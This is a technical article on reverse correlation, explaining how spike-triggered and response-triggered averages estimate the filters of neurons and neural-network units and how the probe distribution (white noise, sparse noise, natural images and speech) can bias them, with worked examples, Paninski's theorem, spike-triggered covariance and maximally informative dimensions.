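# Reverse correlation in neurons and neural networks: how feature estimates depend on the probe distribution

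## What reverse correlation measures in neurons and in network units

Reverse correlation estimates what a neuron, or a unit in an artificial neural network, responds to. An experimenter presents a long run of random inputs, records the responses, and averages the inputs that came before a response. The average has the same form as an input, so for a cell in the visual system it is a small picture. Neurophysiologists usually read this picture as the cell's preferred stimulus. In doing so, they claim that the cell is feature-selective, meaning that it responds more to one kind of input than to others.

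The average also depends on the probe distribution, p(x), from which the experimenter chooses to draw inputs. This distribution may be artificial noise or a collection of natural images. Changing it can change the average even when the neuron or network stays the same.

### Averaging the inputs before a spike

Neurons signal with spikes, which are jumps in membrane voltage of roughly 100 millivolts that last about a millisecond, according to a University of Miami (2021) course on neural coding. Because a spike either happens or doesn't, a recording can be reduced to a list of spike times.

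The stimulus has to become numbers too. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004), in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, take a row of eight pixels that change at random on every time step, and suppose that the cell's response depends on six successive steps. Eight pixels times six steps make 48 numbers. That list is the input vector x, a single point in a space with 48 axes, and a whole experiment is a cloud of such points. The points that preceded a spike form a smaller cloud inside it. The spike-triggered average (STA) is the mean of the smaller cloud, measured from the mean of the whole one:

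STA = (1/N) Σ nᵢxᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of spikes that followed stimulus xᵢ, N is the total number of spikes, and the stimuli have a mean of zero. A stimulus followed by three spikes counts three times, as in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* by Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues.

Two pixels are enough to show the arithmetic. Let +1 mean brighter than grey and −1 darker, and present each combination once to an invented cell:

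| Stimulus (left, right) | Spikes | Spikes × stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 3 | (+3, +3) |
| (+1, −1) | 1 | (+1, −1) |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Sum | 4 | (+4, +2) |

Dividing the sum by the number of spikes, four, gives an STA of (1, 0.5). This suggests that the left pixel drives the cell twice as strongly as the right one.

Across the four stimuli, the two pixels are uncorrelated and vary equally. Random input with those two properties is white noise, and the "snow" on an untuned television comes close to it. If the values also follow a normal distribution, it is Gaussian white noise. If the right pixel had no effect on the cell but usually brightened together with the left one, it would be bright before most spikes, and the average would show it anyway. For a purely linear response, f(x) = w·x, the mean of f(x)x is Cw, where C is the covariance of the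 inputs, so the correlations mix the true weights together. For white noise of variance σ², the mean is σ²w, which is w up to a scale factor.

### Where the method came from

Engineers know this sum as a cross-correlation between input and output. One can compute it by starting from each stimulus and looking ahead to the response, or by starting from each response and looking back to the stimulus. Ringach and Shapley (2004) point out in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology* that both methods add the same products and so give the same total. Looking back takes less computation for a spiking cell, because most moments contain no spike and add zero.

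Reverse correlation entered neuroscience through hearing research. In *Triggered Correlation*, De Boer and Kuyper (1968) measured the correlation between two signals with an average-response computer, which needed a pulse to start each sweep. Threshold crossings in one of the signals triggered the pulses. When both upward and downward crossings triggered pulses, the output was proportional to the true correlation, provided the signals were Gaussian. When only crossings in one direction did, the output had a systematic error.

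Panos Marmarelis and Ken Naka applied white-noise analysis to a chain of neurons in 1972. In a thesis on the catfish retina that year, Marmarelis (1972) found Norbert Wiener's general theory of nonlinear systems impractical for physical systems and instead used cross-correlation, which requires, among other things, that the system not change over time. Ringach and Shapley describe how Erich Sutter mapped a cell in cat visual cortex in 1975 with two tape recorders and a camera. One tape held the positions of a moving dot and the other held the spikes. Sutter played them back with a delay and had each spike trigger an exposure, so the film averaged the exposures.

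Psychologists use a closely related method, the classification image, to study a person's decisions instead of a neuron's responses. The person sees or hears a signal in noise and gives one of two answers. The experimenter averages the noise separately for each answer, then subtracts one average from the other to map which parts of the stimulus influenced the decision. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* traces the idea to Albert Ahumada and to a question about hearing, though nearly all the later work has been on vision. Murray (2011) reviews that work in *Classification images*. The same subtraction can be applied directly to an image classifier, with the predicted label as the answer.

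### The linear-nonlinear model

To call the average an estimate, one has to say what it estimates. The usual answer is the filter of a linear-nonlinear model:

f(x) = g(w·x)

The model multiplies each component of the input x by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function g to give the response f(x). The function g may include a threshold or level off at high values. For spiking cells, a third stage, a Poisson generator, emits spikes at random at the rate f(x), regardless of when the last spike occurred. "The filter" is the vector of weights, w. The response depends only on the input's component along w, so changes to the input perpendicular to w do not affect it. An estimate of w needs to get its direction right, but its length matters little because g can absorb any rescaling.

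This strong assumption greatly reduces the data needed. An experimenter can measure the firing rate along one axis instead of separately in every region of a 48-dimensional space, where the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The STA gives that axis if the symmetry of the probe distribution and the shape of g meet certain conditions, which need separate discussion. Dividing the number of spikes by the number of stimuli at each value of w·x then gives g. Simoncelli and colleagues recover both the axis and g for a simulated neuron in this way from 20,000 stimuli and 950 spikes.

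A neuron may have several filters whose outputs g combines. The span of those filters is the relevant subspace. The STA is still a single vector, at best a mixture of the filters. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell with four filters, each tuned to a different orientation. Its STA was a clean, round centre with a surround, and it had no orientation, so it matched none of the four filters.

### From spikes to activations

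A unit in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units form layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward.

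The procedure needs one substitution. A unit has no spikes to count, so its activation does the weighting, and the result is the response-triggered average:

RTA = Σ f(xᵢ)xᵢ / Σ f(xᵢ)

Take a ReLU unit with weights (2, 1) and no bias, and show it the four stimuli from the table. The sums are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the activations are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the same numbers as the spike counts. The average is again (1, 0.5), which points exactly along the weights. With a unit one can check that by looking, a luxury that physiologists don't have. (Units with other activation functions can go negative, and then the total in the denominator may come close to zero. Dividing by the number of inputs avoids the problem and keeps the direction.)

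Physiologists also use graded weighting. *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* describes adding several hundred noise images to a half-dark, half-bright disc, weighting each noise image by the response it evoked in a retinal cell, and averaging them. The resulting vector is the direction in which the response changes fastest from that disc. This direction depends on the starting image because the cell's receptive field changes with it.

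A unit in the first layer of a network is exactly a linear-nonlinear model, with its weight vector as w. A unit in a later layer is a function of many such units and may have no single direction in input space that can be called its filter, but the average still gives one.

### Why the average can move when the inputs change

If two probe distributions give different averages, the system itself may have changed, or it may be the same while the new inputs fall on a different part of its input-output function. The estimator may also have a different bias for each distribution.

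Adaptation changes a living sensory cell's sensitivity in response to recent input, over periods ranging from days down to the 100 milliseconds between eye movements, according to *Evidence for the intrinsically nonlinear nature of receptive fields in vision*. Naka's group found that a horizontal cell in the catfish retina has a markedly different time course at different mean light levels. The noise used to measure adaptation can also cause it. The experiments in *Cascaded Effects of Spatial Adaptation in the Early Visual System* deliberately induced adaptation by flashing bars two to three times more often at one position than at the others. Adaptation need not change a cell's filter, though. In the whisker pathway, according to *Transformation of Adaptation and Gain Rescaling along the Whisker Sensory Pathway*, changes in stimulus variance left the filters unchanged, and in 21 of 29 recorded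 units they simply rescaled the sensitivity.

The estimated feature can change with the sampled region even if the unit does not adapt. Suppose a second-layer unit adds two ReLUs, f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂ − 3), and we probe it with Gaussian white noise of standard deviation σ. Each component of the response-weighted average input is proportional to the share of inputs that activate the corresponding ReLU. At σ = 1, x₂ exceeds 3 about once in 740 inputs, so the average points along (1, 0.003) and the unit appears to ignore x₂. At σ = 10, the average points along (1, 0.76). Both averages correctly describe the same function over the range that the noise covered in each case.

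Spiking models with constant parameters behave similarly. Famulare and Fairhall (2009), in *Feature selection in simple neurons*, drove two of them with white noise and found that the STA decayed faster as σ grew. *Single neuron computation* gives a geometric account of the effect in another model. The threshold stays fixed, and higher-variance inputs cross a larger part of it.

The average can also be biased, meaning that it misestimates a filter that does exist. If we add a bias term of −1 to the ReLU unit with weights (2, 1), only (+1, +1) of the four stimuli in the table still activates it, so the average is (1, 1). Sparse noise changes one pixel at a time, giving four different stimuli: (+1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, +1) and (0, −1). Only (+1, 0) activates the unit, so the average is (1, 0). Both sets of stimuli are white, but neither average matches the 2-to-1 ratio of the weights. Simoncelli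 and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with a smoother nonlinearity, where sparse noise biased the STA towards one of the axes and uniformly distributed noise biased it towards a corner of the space.

More data doesn't reduce bias. In the toy case, each average already covers every stimulus in its distribution. Sampling error does shrink with more data, and is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of stimulus dimensions to spikes. Schwartz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from work on visual cortex of at least 100 spikes per dimension, but an estimate that meets it can still point in the wrong direction.

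These causes are hard to separate in recordings. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) fitted linear-nonlinear models to 172 marmoset cells, once with white noise and once with natural movies. The surrounds were stronger with the movies in all four groups of cells, which the researchers interpret as adaptation. They acknowledge that ideally a third probe stimulus, shared between the two conditions, would have distinguished a real change in the cells from a difference in how well each stimulus reveals the receptive field, but they had no such recordings.

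In a trained network with frozen weights, the function from input to activation is the same whatever the experimenter presents. If two probe distributions give different features for one unit, the difference must therefore come from the sampled region or from bias in the estimate. This raises more sharply than in a living cell the question of which feature, if any, is the unit's own.

In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall distinguish the filter that best reconstructs a stimulus from spikes from the filters that govern spiking. The first necessarily depends on the stimulus ensemble, while the others are, at least in simple model neurons, properties of the model alone. By that standard, the ReLU unit with weights (2, 1) has a feature that does not depend on the ensemble, and both of its biased averages failed to recover it. The unit that adds two ReLUs has a relevant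 subspace that does not depend on the ensemble, the plane of x₁ and x₂, but no direction in that plane is a better candidate for its feature than the others until the size of the inputs is specified.

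## When the average recovers a unit's filter

Two kinds of white noise gave two different wrong estimates of the filter for the ReLU unit with weights (2, 1) and a bias of −1. Uncorrelated inputs of equal variance therefore don't guarantee that the average recovers a unit's filter. For a response that depends on a single filter, f(x) = g(w·x), we know exactly which probe distributions do.

### Pairing each input with its mirror image

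Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, gives a short geometric proof. Suppose the probe distribution is radially symmetric, so that any two inputs of the same length are equally probable. Write ŵ for the filter scaled to length one, and split an input into a part along the filter and a part u perpendicular to it:

x = aŵ + u, where a = ŵ·x

The mirror image of this input is x* = aŵ − u. It has the same length as x, so it turns up equally often. It also has the same component along the filter, so it evokes the same response. When the average adds the two with equal weight, the perpendicular parts cancel and 2aŵ remains. Every input has such a partner, so the whole sum lies along the filter:

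E[x f(x)] = E[a f(x)] ŵ

Dividing by the mean response gives the spike-triggered or response-triggered average, which points the same way.

The argument does not depend on the shape of g, which may have a threshold, level off, jump, or rise and fall again. If g decreases, the factor E[a f(x)] is negative and the average points along −w. This is still the same filter, because a change in the sign or scale of w can be offset by changing g. The average recovers the filter unless this factor is exactly zero.

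An experimenter who draws every pixel independently has only one way to get radial symmetry, which is to draw from a normal distribution. No other distribution with independent components has it. (Inputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere also qualify, but their components are not independent.)

Chichilnisky showed Gaussian noise to macaque retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain. The red, green and blue intensities at each point of a screen varied independently. One cell's average had a bright centre with a weak dark surround, and going back in time from the spike, it faded to grey at about 200 milliseconds. If the linear-nonlinear model holds for the cell, then because the noise is symmetric, we can read this average as the cell's weights and the 200 milliseconds as the length of its memory, without knowing g.

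### The same result by calculus

Gaussian white noise allows a second derivation, which also shows what the average measures when the response is more complicated. The density p(x) is proportional to exp(−|x|²/2σ²). Differentiating it with respect to one component gives ∂p/∂xᵢ = −xᵢp/σ², or xᵢp = −σ² ∂p/∂xᵢ. Put this into the mean of xᵢf(x) and integrate by parts:

E[xᵢ f(x)] = −σ² ∫ f (∂p/∂xᵢ) dx = σ² ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ) p dx

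The boundary term vanishes as long as the response grows more slowly than the Gaussian tails shrink. Collecting the components gives

E[x f(x)] = σ² E[∇f(x)]

The gradient ∇f is the direction in which the response rises fastest at a given input. Up to a scale factor, then, the average is the mean gradient over the probe distribution. For a one-filter response the gradient is g′(w·x)w, which lies along w at every input, so

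E[x f(x)] = σ² E[g′(w·x)] w

Statisticians call the identity Stein's lemma and usually cite Stein's *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (1981) for it. This form of the identity requires a response without jumps. A ReLU meets that condition despite its kink, but a unit that switches on abruptly at a threshold does not, so that case requires the symmetry proof. If the Gaussian inputs are correlated, their covariance C replaces σ², and multiplying the average by the inverse of C, a step called whitening, recovers w.

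The identity holds for any number of filters. It explains the averages of the unit that adds two ReLUs, because each ReLU's mean slope is the fraction of inputs that activate it.

Communications engineers had a version of the one-filter result much earlier. Bussgang (1952), in *Crosscorrelation functions of amplitude-distorted Gaussian signals*, takes two correlated Gaussian signals and passes one of them through an arbitrary distorting function V. The cross-correlation keeps its shape and changes only by a constant factor, however severe the distortion. If the signals u and v have unit variance and correlation r, the mean of u for a given v is rv, and therefore

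E[u V(v)] = r E[v V(v)]

The last expectation depends only on the distortion. To apply this to a neuron, let u be one pixel, v the filter output w·x and V the function g. Before the distortion, each pixel's correlation with the filter output is proportional to its weight. The distortion multiplies all these correlations by the same constant, so they remain proportional to the weights. For a linear rectifier, which is a ReLU, Bussgang calculates this constant as one half.

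The report also proposed deliberately clipping one signal to two values, so that a correlator could use it to switch the other signal on and off instead of multiplying the two continuously. Spikes similarly switch the stimulus in and out of a spike-triggered average.

### Paninski's theorem

An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the data grow without limit. Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, settles when the STA is consistent for a one-filter neuron:

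- If p is radially symmetric, and the mean of w·x over the inputs that preceded spikes is not zero, the STA converges to the direction of w.
- If p is radially symmetric but that mean is zero, it does not.
- If p is not radially symmetric, there is some response function for which the STA stays wrong even with infinite data.

For the whitened average, the symmetry condition applies to the inputs after whitening. Elliptical distributions therefore also meet the condition, because they are radially symmetric distributions stretched along some axes, and whitening undoes the stretch. Most of the positive half of the theorem was already known. The converse for asymmetric distributions was new, and Paninski calls it "perhaps surprisingly stringent".

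All of this assumes that the response depends on the input only through w·x. A neuron cannot fire again for a moment after a spike, so its response also depends on its recent spikes, and through them on earlier inputs. Paninski shows that this dependence can pull the average away from w even under radially symmetric noise. The proposed remedy divides each spike's weight by the factor by which recent spiking changed the cell's firing probability. A unit that computes its activation from the current input alone does not have this problem.

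### White noise that gives the wrong filter

Two inputs are enough to see the converse at work. Let each of them independently take the values −3, 0 and 3 with probabilities 1/18, 8/9 and 1/18. Each then has a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated, so this is white noise. A unit fires, with f(x) = 1, when 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds a threshold. Its filter (2, 1) lies at 26.6° from the x₁ axis. Of the nine possible inputs, four give a positive sum:

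| Input (x₁, x₂) | 2x₁ + x₂ | Probability | Threshold 5 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 9 | 1/324 | fires | fires |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 16/324 | fires | fires |
| (3, −3) | 3 | 1/324 | silent | fires |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 16/324 | silent | fires |

With the threshold at 5, x₁ is always 3 when the unit fires, and x₂ is 3 in only one case out of 17. The average is (3, 0.18), at 3.4°, so the unit appears to ignore x₂. With the threshold at 2, the average is (1.59, 1.41), at 41.6°, and the unit appears to weigh its two inputs almost equally. These averages are exact expectations, and whitening doesn't change them because C is already the identity matrix. Gaussian white noise of the same variance gives (2.31, 1.16) for threshold 5 and (1.29, 0.64) for threshold 2, both at 26.6°.

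The mirror image of (3, 0) is (1.8, 2.4), which has the same length and gives the same sum, 6. Gaussian noise produces inputs near these two points equally often, so their parts perpendicular to the filter cancel in the average. The three-valued noise never produces (1.8, 2.4), so nothing cancels the perpendicular part of (3, 0).

If w were (1, 0) or (1, 1), the mirror image of each of the nine inputs would be another of the nine, or the same one, with equal probability, and the average would be right at any threshold. Schwartz and colleagues note that the average is also unbiased for a purely linear neuron, or a linear one followed by half-wave rectification. To see why this holds for the rectified neuron, write a ReLU as half a straight line plus half an absolute value, max(0, s) = s/2 + |s|/2. The absolute value is the same for x and −x, so its contribution cancels whenever the noise is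 symmetric under a change of sign, leaving the straight line's contribution of Cw/2. This is why the average was right for the ReLU unit without a bias term in the four-stimulus example, and why a bias of −1 made it wrong.

Paninski proves the converse, that p must be radially symmetric if the average is right for every filter v and every g. The average must then be right for a cell that fires only when v·x falls in some narrow range, so the inputs in this slice of the distribution have no mean component perpendicular to v. The Fourier transform of p at a vector s is the mean of exp(i s·x), and its derivative in a direction t perpendicular to s is the mean of i(t·x)exp(i s·x). Within a slice where s·x is fixed, the exponential is constant and t·x averages to zero, so the derivative is zero. The transform therefore stays the same as s moves around a sphere centered on the origin, so both the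 transform and p are radially symmetric. Any other distribution has at least one slice whose mean has a component perpendicular to v, and a cell that fires only for that slice gives a wrong average.

Statisticians face the same limit in regression. They require the mean of x, among inputs that share a value of w·x, to be a linear function of that value, and call this a linear conditional mean. Li and Dong (2009) explain in *Dimension reduction for nonelliptically distributed predictors* that analysts have to assume this for every direction because they do not know w. Eaton showed in 1986 that only elliptical distributions satisfy the condition for every direction.

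### How large the error gets

The converse guarantees that a bad combination of filter and g exists, which is a weaker claim than that most combinations are bad. For independent inputs with a common symmetric distribution, one can expand the average in powers of the weights. Its i-th component is

σ² E[g′] wᵢ + (κ/6) E[g‴] wᵢ³ + …

Here κ is the fourth cumulant of each input, a measure of how heavy the tails are. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for noise with rare large values, and negative for uniform noise.

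The cubic term distorts the ratios between the estimated weights. If w·x is roughly normal and g is a sharp threshold, E[g‴] changes sign when the threshold is one standard deviation of w·x above the mean. When the threshold is higher than that, noise with rare large values exaggerates the larger weights. When it is just below, the same noise makes the estimated weights more equal. The two thresholds in the example are 2.24 and 0.89 standard deviations above the mean, and their errors have the signs the formula predicts, although its later terms also matter with only two inputs.

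When a filter spreads over many inputs, each weight is small compared with the length of w, and its cube is negligible. The error falls from 23° to about half a degree with 200 inputs that have the same three-valued distribution, half with a weight of 2 and half with a weight of 1, if the threshold stays at 2.24 standard deviations. *The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010) cites similar, more general results. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1984 that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are close to normal, and Hall and Li argued in 1993 that the conditional mean is approximately linear when there are many variables.

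Some filters a neuron might have are exceptions, though. If the filter uses only two of the 200 inputs, with weights 2 and 1 and the threshold at 5, the average is still 3.4° away from the filter. The other 198 inputs average to zero. The error depends on how many pixels the filter covers, so adding pixels that the filter ignores doesn't reduce the error.

This matters because experimenters often use binary, uniform or sparse noise. Schwartz and colleagues say that such noise is easy to generate and that its higher contrast generally makes cells fire more. They add that people often justify using it by assuming that the filters are smooth compared with the pixels. That assumption seems reasonable for a receptive field many pixels wide, but it is a poor one for a field that covers only two or three. Natural images and sounds are much further from radially symmetric, so they need estimators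 that don't rely on that symmetry.

### When the average is zero

Complex cells in the visual cortex respond about equally to a bright bar on a dark background and a dark bar on a bright one. A one-filter model of such a cell has an even function g, with g(−s) = g(s), as in f(x) = (w·x)². Under radially symmetric noise, the inputs x and −x are equally probable and evoke equal responses, so their contributions cancel and the average is zero. The Gaussian identity gives the same result, because g′ is odd and its mean is therefore zero.

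With finite data, an experimenter still gets a picture, but it is only sampling noise. Schwartz and colleagues simulated an ideal complex cell, which squares the outputs of two oriented filters and adds the results. After 50,000 stimuli and 4,298 spikes, the spike-triggered average had no visible structure.

This failure also depends on the probe distribution. If we centre the Gaussian noise on an image μ instead of on uniform grey, and measure the average from μ, the identity gives 2σ²(w·μ)w for the squaring cell. This vector lies along the filter, or is zero if μ is perpendicular to the filter.

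Real complex cells are only roughly symmetric, so their average is small but not zero, and the practical problem is the amount of data. Paninski also derived the rate at which the error shrinks. For Gaussian white noise in d dimensions and a large number N of spikes, the typical angle between the STA and w, in radians, is

σ√(d − 1) / (|m|√N)

where m is the mean of ŵ·x over the inputs that preceded spikes. There are d − 1 directions perpendicular to the filter, and sampling noise pushes the estimate along all of them. A nearly symmetric cell has a small m and therefore a large error.

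Suppose we probe the example's two-input unit with 48-dimensional Gaussian noise until it has fired 4,800 times, which meets the rule of thumb of 100 spikes per dimension. The formula gives an error of about 2.2° with the threshold at 5 and 3.9° with the threshold at 2. Each spike is more informative at the higher threshold, but only 1.3% of inputs evoke a spike, compared with 19% at the lower threshold. Stimuli with more dimensions require more spikes for the same accuracy. One of Chichilnisky's examples, a colour display with 256 pixels and a memory of 15 time steps, has 11,520 dimensions and would need about 245 times as many spikes as the 48-dimensional stimulus.

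### Spike-triggered covariance

The squaring cell fires for inputs that lie far along its filter w in either direction. The inputs that precede its spikes therefore have the same mean as the noise but are more spread out along w. With Gaussian white noise of variance 1, their variance is 3 along w and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

Spike-triggered covariance looks for directions like this. The experimenter computes the covariance matrix of the inputs that preceded spikes,

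Cₛ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ nᵢ(xᵢ − STA)(xᵢ − STA)ᵀ

and finds its eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular axes that includes those of largest and smallest variance. An axis whose variance differs reliably from σ² belongs to the relevant subspace. For the simulated complex cell, two axes stood out clearly from the rest, and together they spanned the same plane as the model's two filters.

Comparing each variance with σ² works only if keeping just the inputs that precede spikes doesn't change the variance along irrelevant directions. Gaussian white noise meets this condition because its components perpendicular to the filters are independent of those along them. Radial symmetry alone does not guarantee it. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, illustrate the problem with inputs that lie on a ring, where a large component along one axis forces a small one along the other. If the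 squaring cell receives inputs from a circle with variance 1 along each axis, the variance before spikes is 1.5 along the filter and 0.5 perpendicular to it. An analyst would wrongly conclude that both directions drive the cell.

Paninski proves that for any non-Gaussian distribution, some response function makes the standard method fail. In one construction by Paninski and Odelia Schwartz, the estimate converges to a direction perpendicular to the true filter even though the noise is radially symmetric. In the statistical literature, Li and Dong likewise note that the inputs have to be normal if, for every direction, the conditional mean is linear and the conditional variance is constant.

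Samengo and Gollisch show that, for radially symmetric noise, the variance changes by exactly the same amount along all irrelevant directions. When there are many such directions, the analyst can therefore look for axes whose variance differs from this common value instead of from σ². This correction does not contradict Paninski's theorem, which concerns the comparison with σ². It also extends to elliptical noise, but not to noise whose distribution has corners, such as binary noise. When Schwartz and colleagues used binary noise to probe a simulated neuron with two suppressive filters, the analysis returned four, two of them false. They removed the false ones by adjusting the stimuli so that their covariance was the same at every value of the STA's output, but they know of no general solution.

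Neither method wastes much data when its conditions hold. In *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025) study how many samples it takes to find a single direction under any radially symmetric distribution, and argue that the difficulty depends on rotational symmetry rather than normality. With Gaussian inputs, the number of samples needed depends on the lowest-order statistic of w·x that the response carries information about. For a cell that either spikes or does not, order 1 means that the mean of w·x before spikes differs from its overall mean, which is Paninski's condition for the STA. Order 2 means that the mean is unchanged but the variance differs, as in a complex cell. In both cases the number of samples needed grows in proportion to d. For a higher order k it grows as d to the power k/2, even with the best methods that run in reasonable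 time. Cells with these higher orders may be rare, since Schwartz and colleagues report that most known physiological nonlinearities change the mean, the variance or both.

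## Natural inputs and estimators that correct for them

Photographs and recorded speech resemble what eyes and ears normally receive, and in some higher sensory areas they drive neurons better than white noise does. But their distributions are far from radially symmetric, so reverse correlation can misestimate the filter. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and these correlations blur the average. Whitening removes the blur when the inputs are Gaussian, but natural inputs also have non-Gaussian structure, which can bias the estimate even after whitening.

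### Whitening as linear regression

Suppose three pixels in a row each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours and 0.64 between the two end pixels. A linear unit that responds only to the middle pixel has the filter w = (0, 1, 0), but its response-weighted average input is Cw = (0.8, 1, 0.8), where C is the pixels' covariance matrix. The average includes the end pixels only because they are correlated with the middle one. Multiplying it by C⁻¹ recovers w.

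This operation is the same as linear regression. Suppose we want the weights v that best predict the response from the pixels, meaning that they minimise the mean of (f(x) − v·x)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

E[x f(x)] = E[x xᵀ] v = Cv

and so v = C⁻¹E[x f(x)], the whitened average. Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, note that if the mean response really is linear, this estimate is unbiased whatever the distribution of the inputs.

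If the response is nonlinear, the regression finds the best linear approximation to f under the probe distribution. Like a straight line fitted to a curve, this approximation depends on where the data points lie. For a one-filter unit and Gaussian inputs, the fitted weights still point along w, but other inputs may produce nonzero weights for pixels that the unit ignores.

Whitening can increase the error, as an example with four equally likely two-pixel inputs shows. The inputs are (−3, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (3, 1). The second pixel is bright whenever the first is far from grey in either direction, yet the two are uncorrelated. A unit with response f(x) = max(0, x₁ − 1) reads only the first pixel, so its true filter points along (1, 0). Only (3, 1) activates the unit, so the response-weighted average is (3, 1), which is 18° from the true filter. The variances of the two pixels are 5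 and 1, so whitening turns the average into (0.6, 1) and more than triples the error, to 59°. For the linear unit f(x) = x₁, the same four inputs give exactly (1, 0) after whitening.

### How much error whitening leaves

Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, work out what happens when the inputs are only slightly non-Gaussian. They multiply a Gaussian density by exp(εH(x)), where ε is small and H describes the departure from normality. For a filter of length one and s = w·x, the whitened average is then

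constant × w + ε E[(f − s E[g′]) ∇H]

The second term is the error. It disappears if the inputs are Gaussian, because then ε is zero, or if the response is linear, because then f equals s E[g′].

Photographs are more than slightly non-Gaussian, so the researchers turned to simulation. They probed a model of a simple cell with 30-by-30-pixel patches of black-and-white photographs. Simple cells are neurons in visual cortex that respond to light and dark bars of a particular orientation and position. The model has one filter and fires when the filter's output (standard deviation 1) plus Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.31) exceeds a threshold of 1.84. About one patch in 20 evoked a spike.

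To rule out sampling noise from the spikes, they weighted each patch by the model's exact firing probability instead of counting simulated spikes. They then whitened the average and measured its projection on the true filter, which is the cosine of the angle between the two. The projection was about 0.14, or an angle of 82°. A random direction in 900 dimensions typically has a projection of about 0.03, so the whitened average retained very little of the filter.

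Two further simulations support the explanation. Whitening recovered the filter when the photographs were replaced with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. It also recovered the filter from the photographs when the noise inside the model cell was about six times as large as the filter's output, because that much noise smooths the threshold into a nearly straight line. The figure of 0.14 applies to one filter and one fairly sharp threshold, and the error shrinks as the response becomes more linear.

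Milder departures from symmetry distort the estimate less. In *Discriminative Learning of Receptive Fields from Responses to Non-Gaussian Stimulus Ensembles* (2014), Meyer, Diepenbrock and colleagues probed a model neuron with uncorrelated noise that had a long tail of high values. The true filter had a positive and a negative lobe of equal size. The average kept this general shape, but its positive lobe was about half the size of its negative one. They also probed a model with a squaring or cubing nonlinearity, using a whitened set of 80,000 striped patterns. The average then had extra stripes well outside the filter's real extent.

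Whitening divides the component of the average along each principal axis by the variance of the inputs along that axis. In photographs, coarse patterns vary a lot and fine ones very little, so with real recordings, whitening greatly magnifies any sampling error in the fine detail. Ridge regression limits this magnification by adding a constant to every variance before dividing, but it leaves some of the blur and does not correct the non-Gaussian bias.

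### Maximally informative dimensions

If the response depends on the input only through w·x, then w·x carries all the information that the input holds about the response. This is true under every probe distribution. Sharpee and colleagues therefore search for the direction v whose projection s = v·x is most informative about whether the cell fires, a method they call maximally informative dimensions. They measure the information in bits per spike:

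I(v) = Σₛ P(s | spike) log₂ [P(s | spike) / P(s)]

P(s) is the distribution of projections over all inputs, and P(s | spike) is their distribution over the inputs that preceded spikes.

If a noiseless cell fires for the 5% of inputs with the largest w·x, every projection onto w that leads to a spike is 20 times as common before spikes as in general, so I(w) is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. Along another direction, inputs that evoke a spike can have the same projection as inputs that don't, which lowers the ratio and therefore the information. No direction can exceed the total information per spike, and for a one-filter cell only w reaches it.

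The search for one filter goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting direction v. One of the presented images is good enough.
2. Project every input onto v and make two histograms, one of all the projections and one of those that preceded spikes.
3. Compute I(v) from the histograms.
4. Compute the gradient of I, the direction in which a small change of v adds the most information.
5. Move v along that gradient to the point where the information is highest. Occasionally accept a point with less information, so that the search does not get stuck on a local peak. The probability of accepting a loss of ΔI is exp(−ΔI/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 1 and falls by 5% after each move.
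6. Repeat from step 2 until v settles, then divide the spike histogram by the overall one. Apart from a scale factor, the ratio is g.

The formula for the gradient explains why non-Gaussian inputs don't bias the result:

∇I = ∫ P(s) [E(x | s, spike) − E(x | s)] (d/ds)[P(s | spike)/P(s)] ds

The first bracket takes inputs that share the same projection s and compares the mean of those that preceded spikes with the mean of all of them. If v is the true filter, these inputs all have the same chance of evoking a spike, so the two means are equal and the gradient is zero, regardless of how the inputs are distributed. The spike-triggered average compares the means without holding s fixed, so it also reflects anything else that varies with s.

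For the model simple cell, this search used about 50,000 spikes to find a vector with a projection of 0.920 ± 0.006 on the true filter. That is much better than 0.14, but the vector is still 23° from the true filter. At one spike per 20 patches, 50,000 spikes require about a million patches, which would take more than four and a half hours to show at 60 per second.

Sharpee and colleagues estimate that the projection falls short of a perfect 1 by roughly D/(2N), where D is the number of input dimensions and N is the number of spikes. With 900 pixels and 50,000 spikes, the formula gives 0.009, well below the 0.08 they observed, so it is more useful for predicting how the error scales than how large it is.

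### One neuron, two languages

The same researchers also simulated an auditory neuron with one filter, like those of neurons in the cochlea. The filter spanned 500 samples of sound, or about 11 milliseconds. They probed the neuron with two recordings of the same length, one of a native English speaker reading English prose and one of a native Russian speaker reading Russian prose. Both recordings had sound-pressure distributions with long, almost exponential tails, but their power spectra differed.

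The two spike-triggered averages differed from each other, and both were broader than the filter. An experimenter with only the averages might conclude that the neuron is tuned to different features in the two languages, even though the neuron had not changed. The two information-maximising vectors overlapped almost perfectly with each other and with the true filter.

These averages were not whitened, so they disagree mainly because the correlations differ. The simple-cell simulation is better evidence that whitening itself fails.

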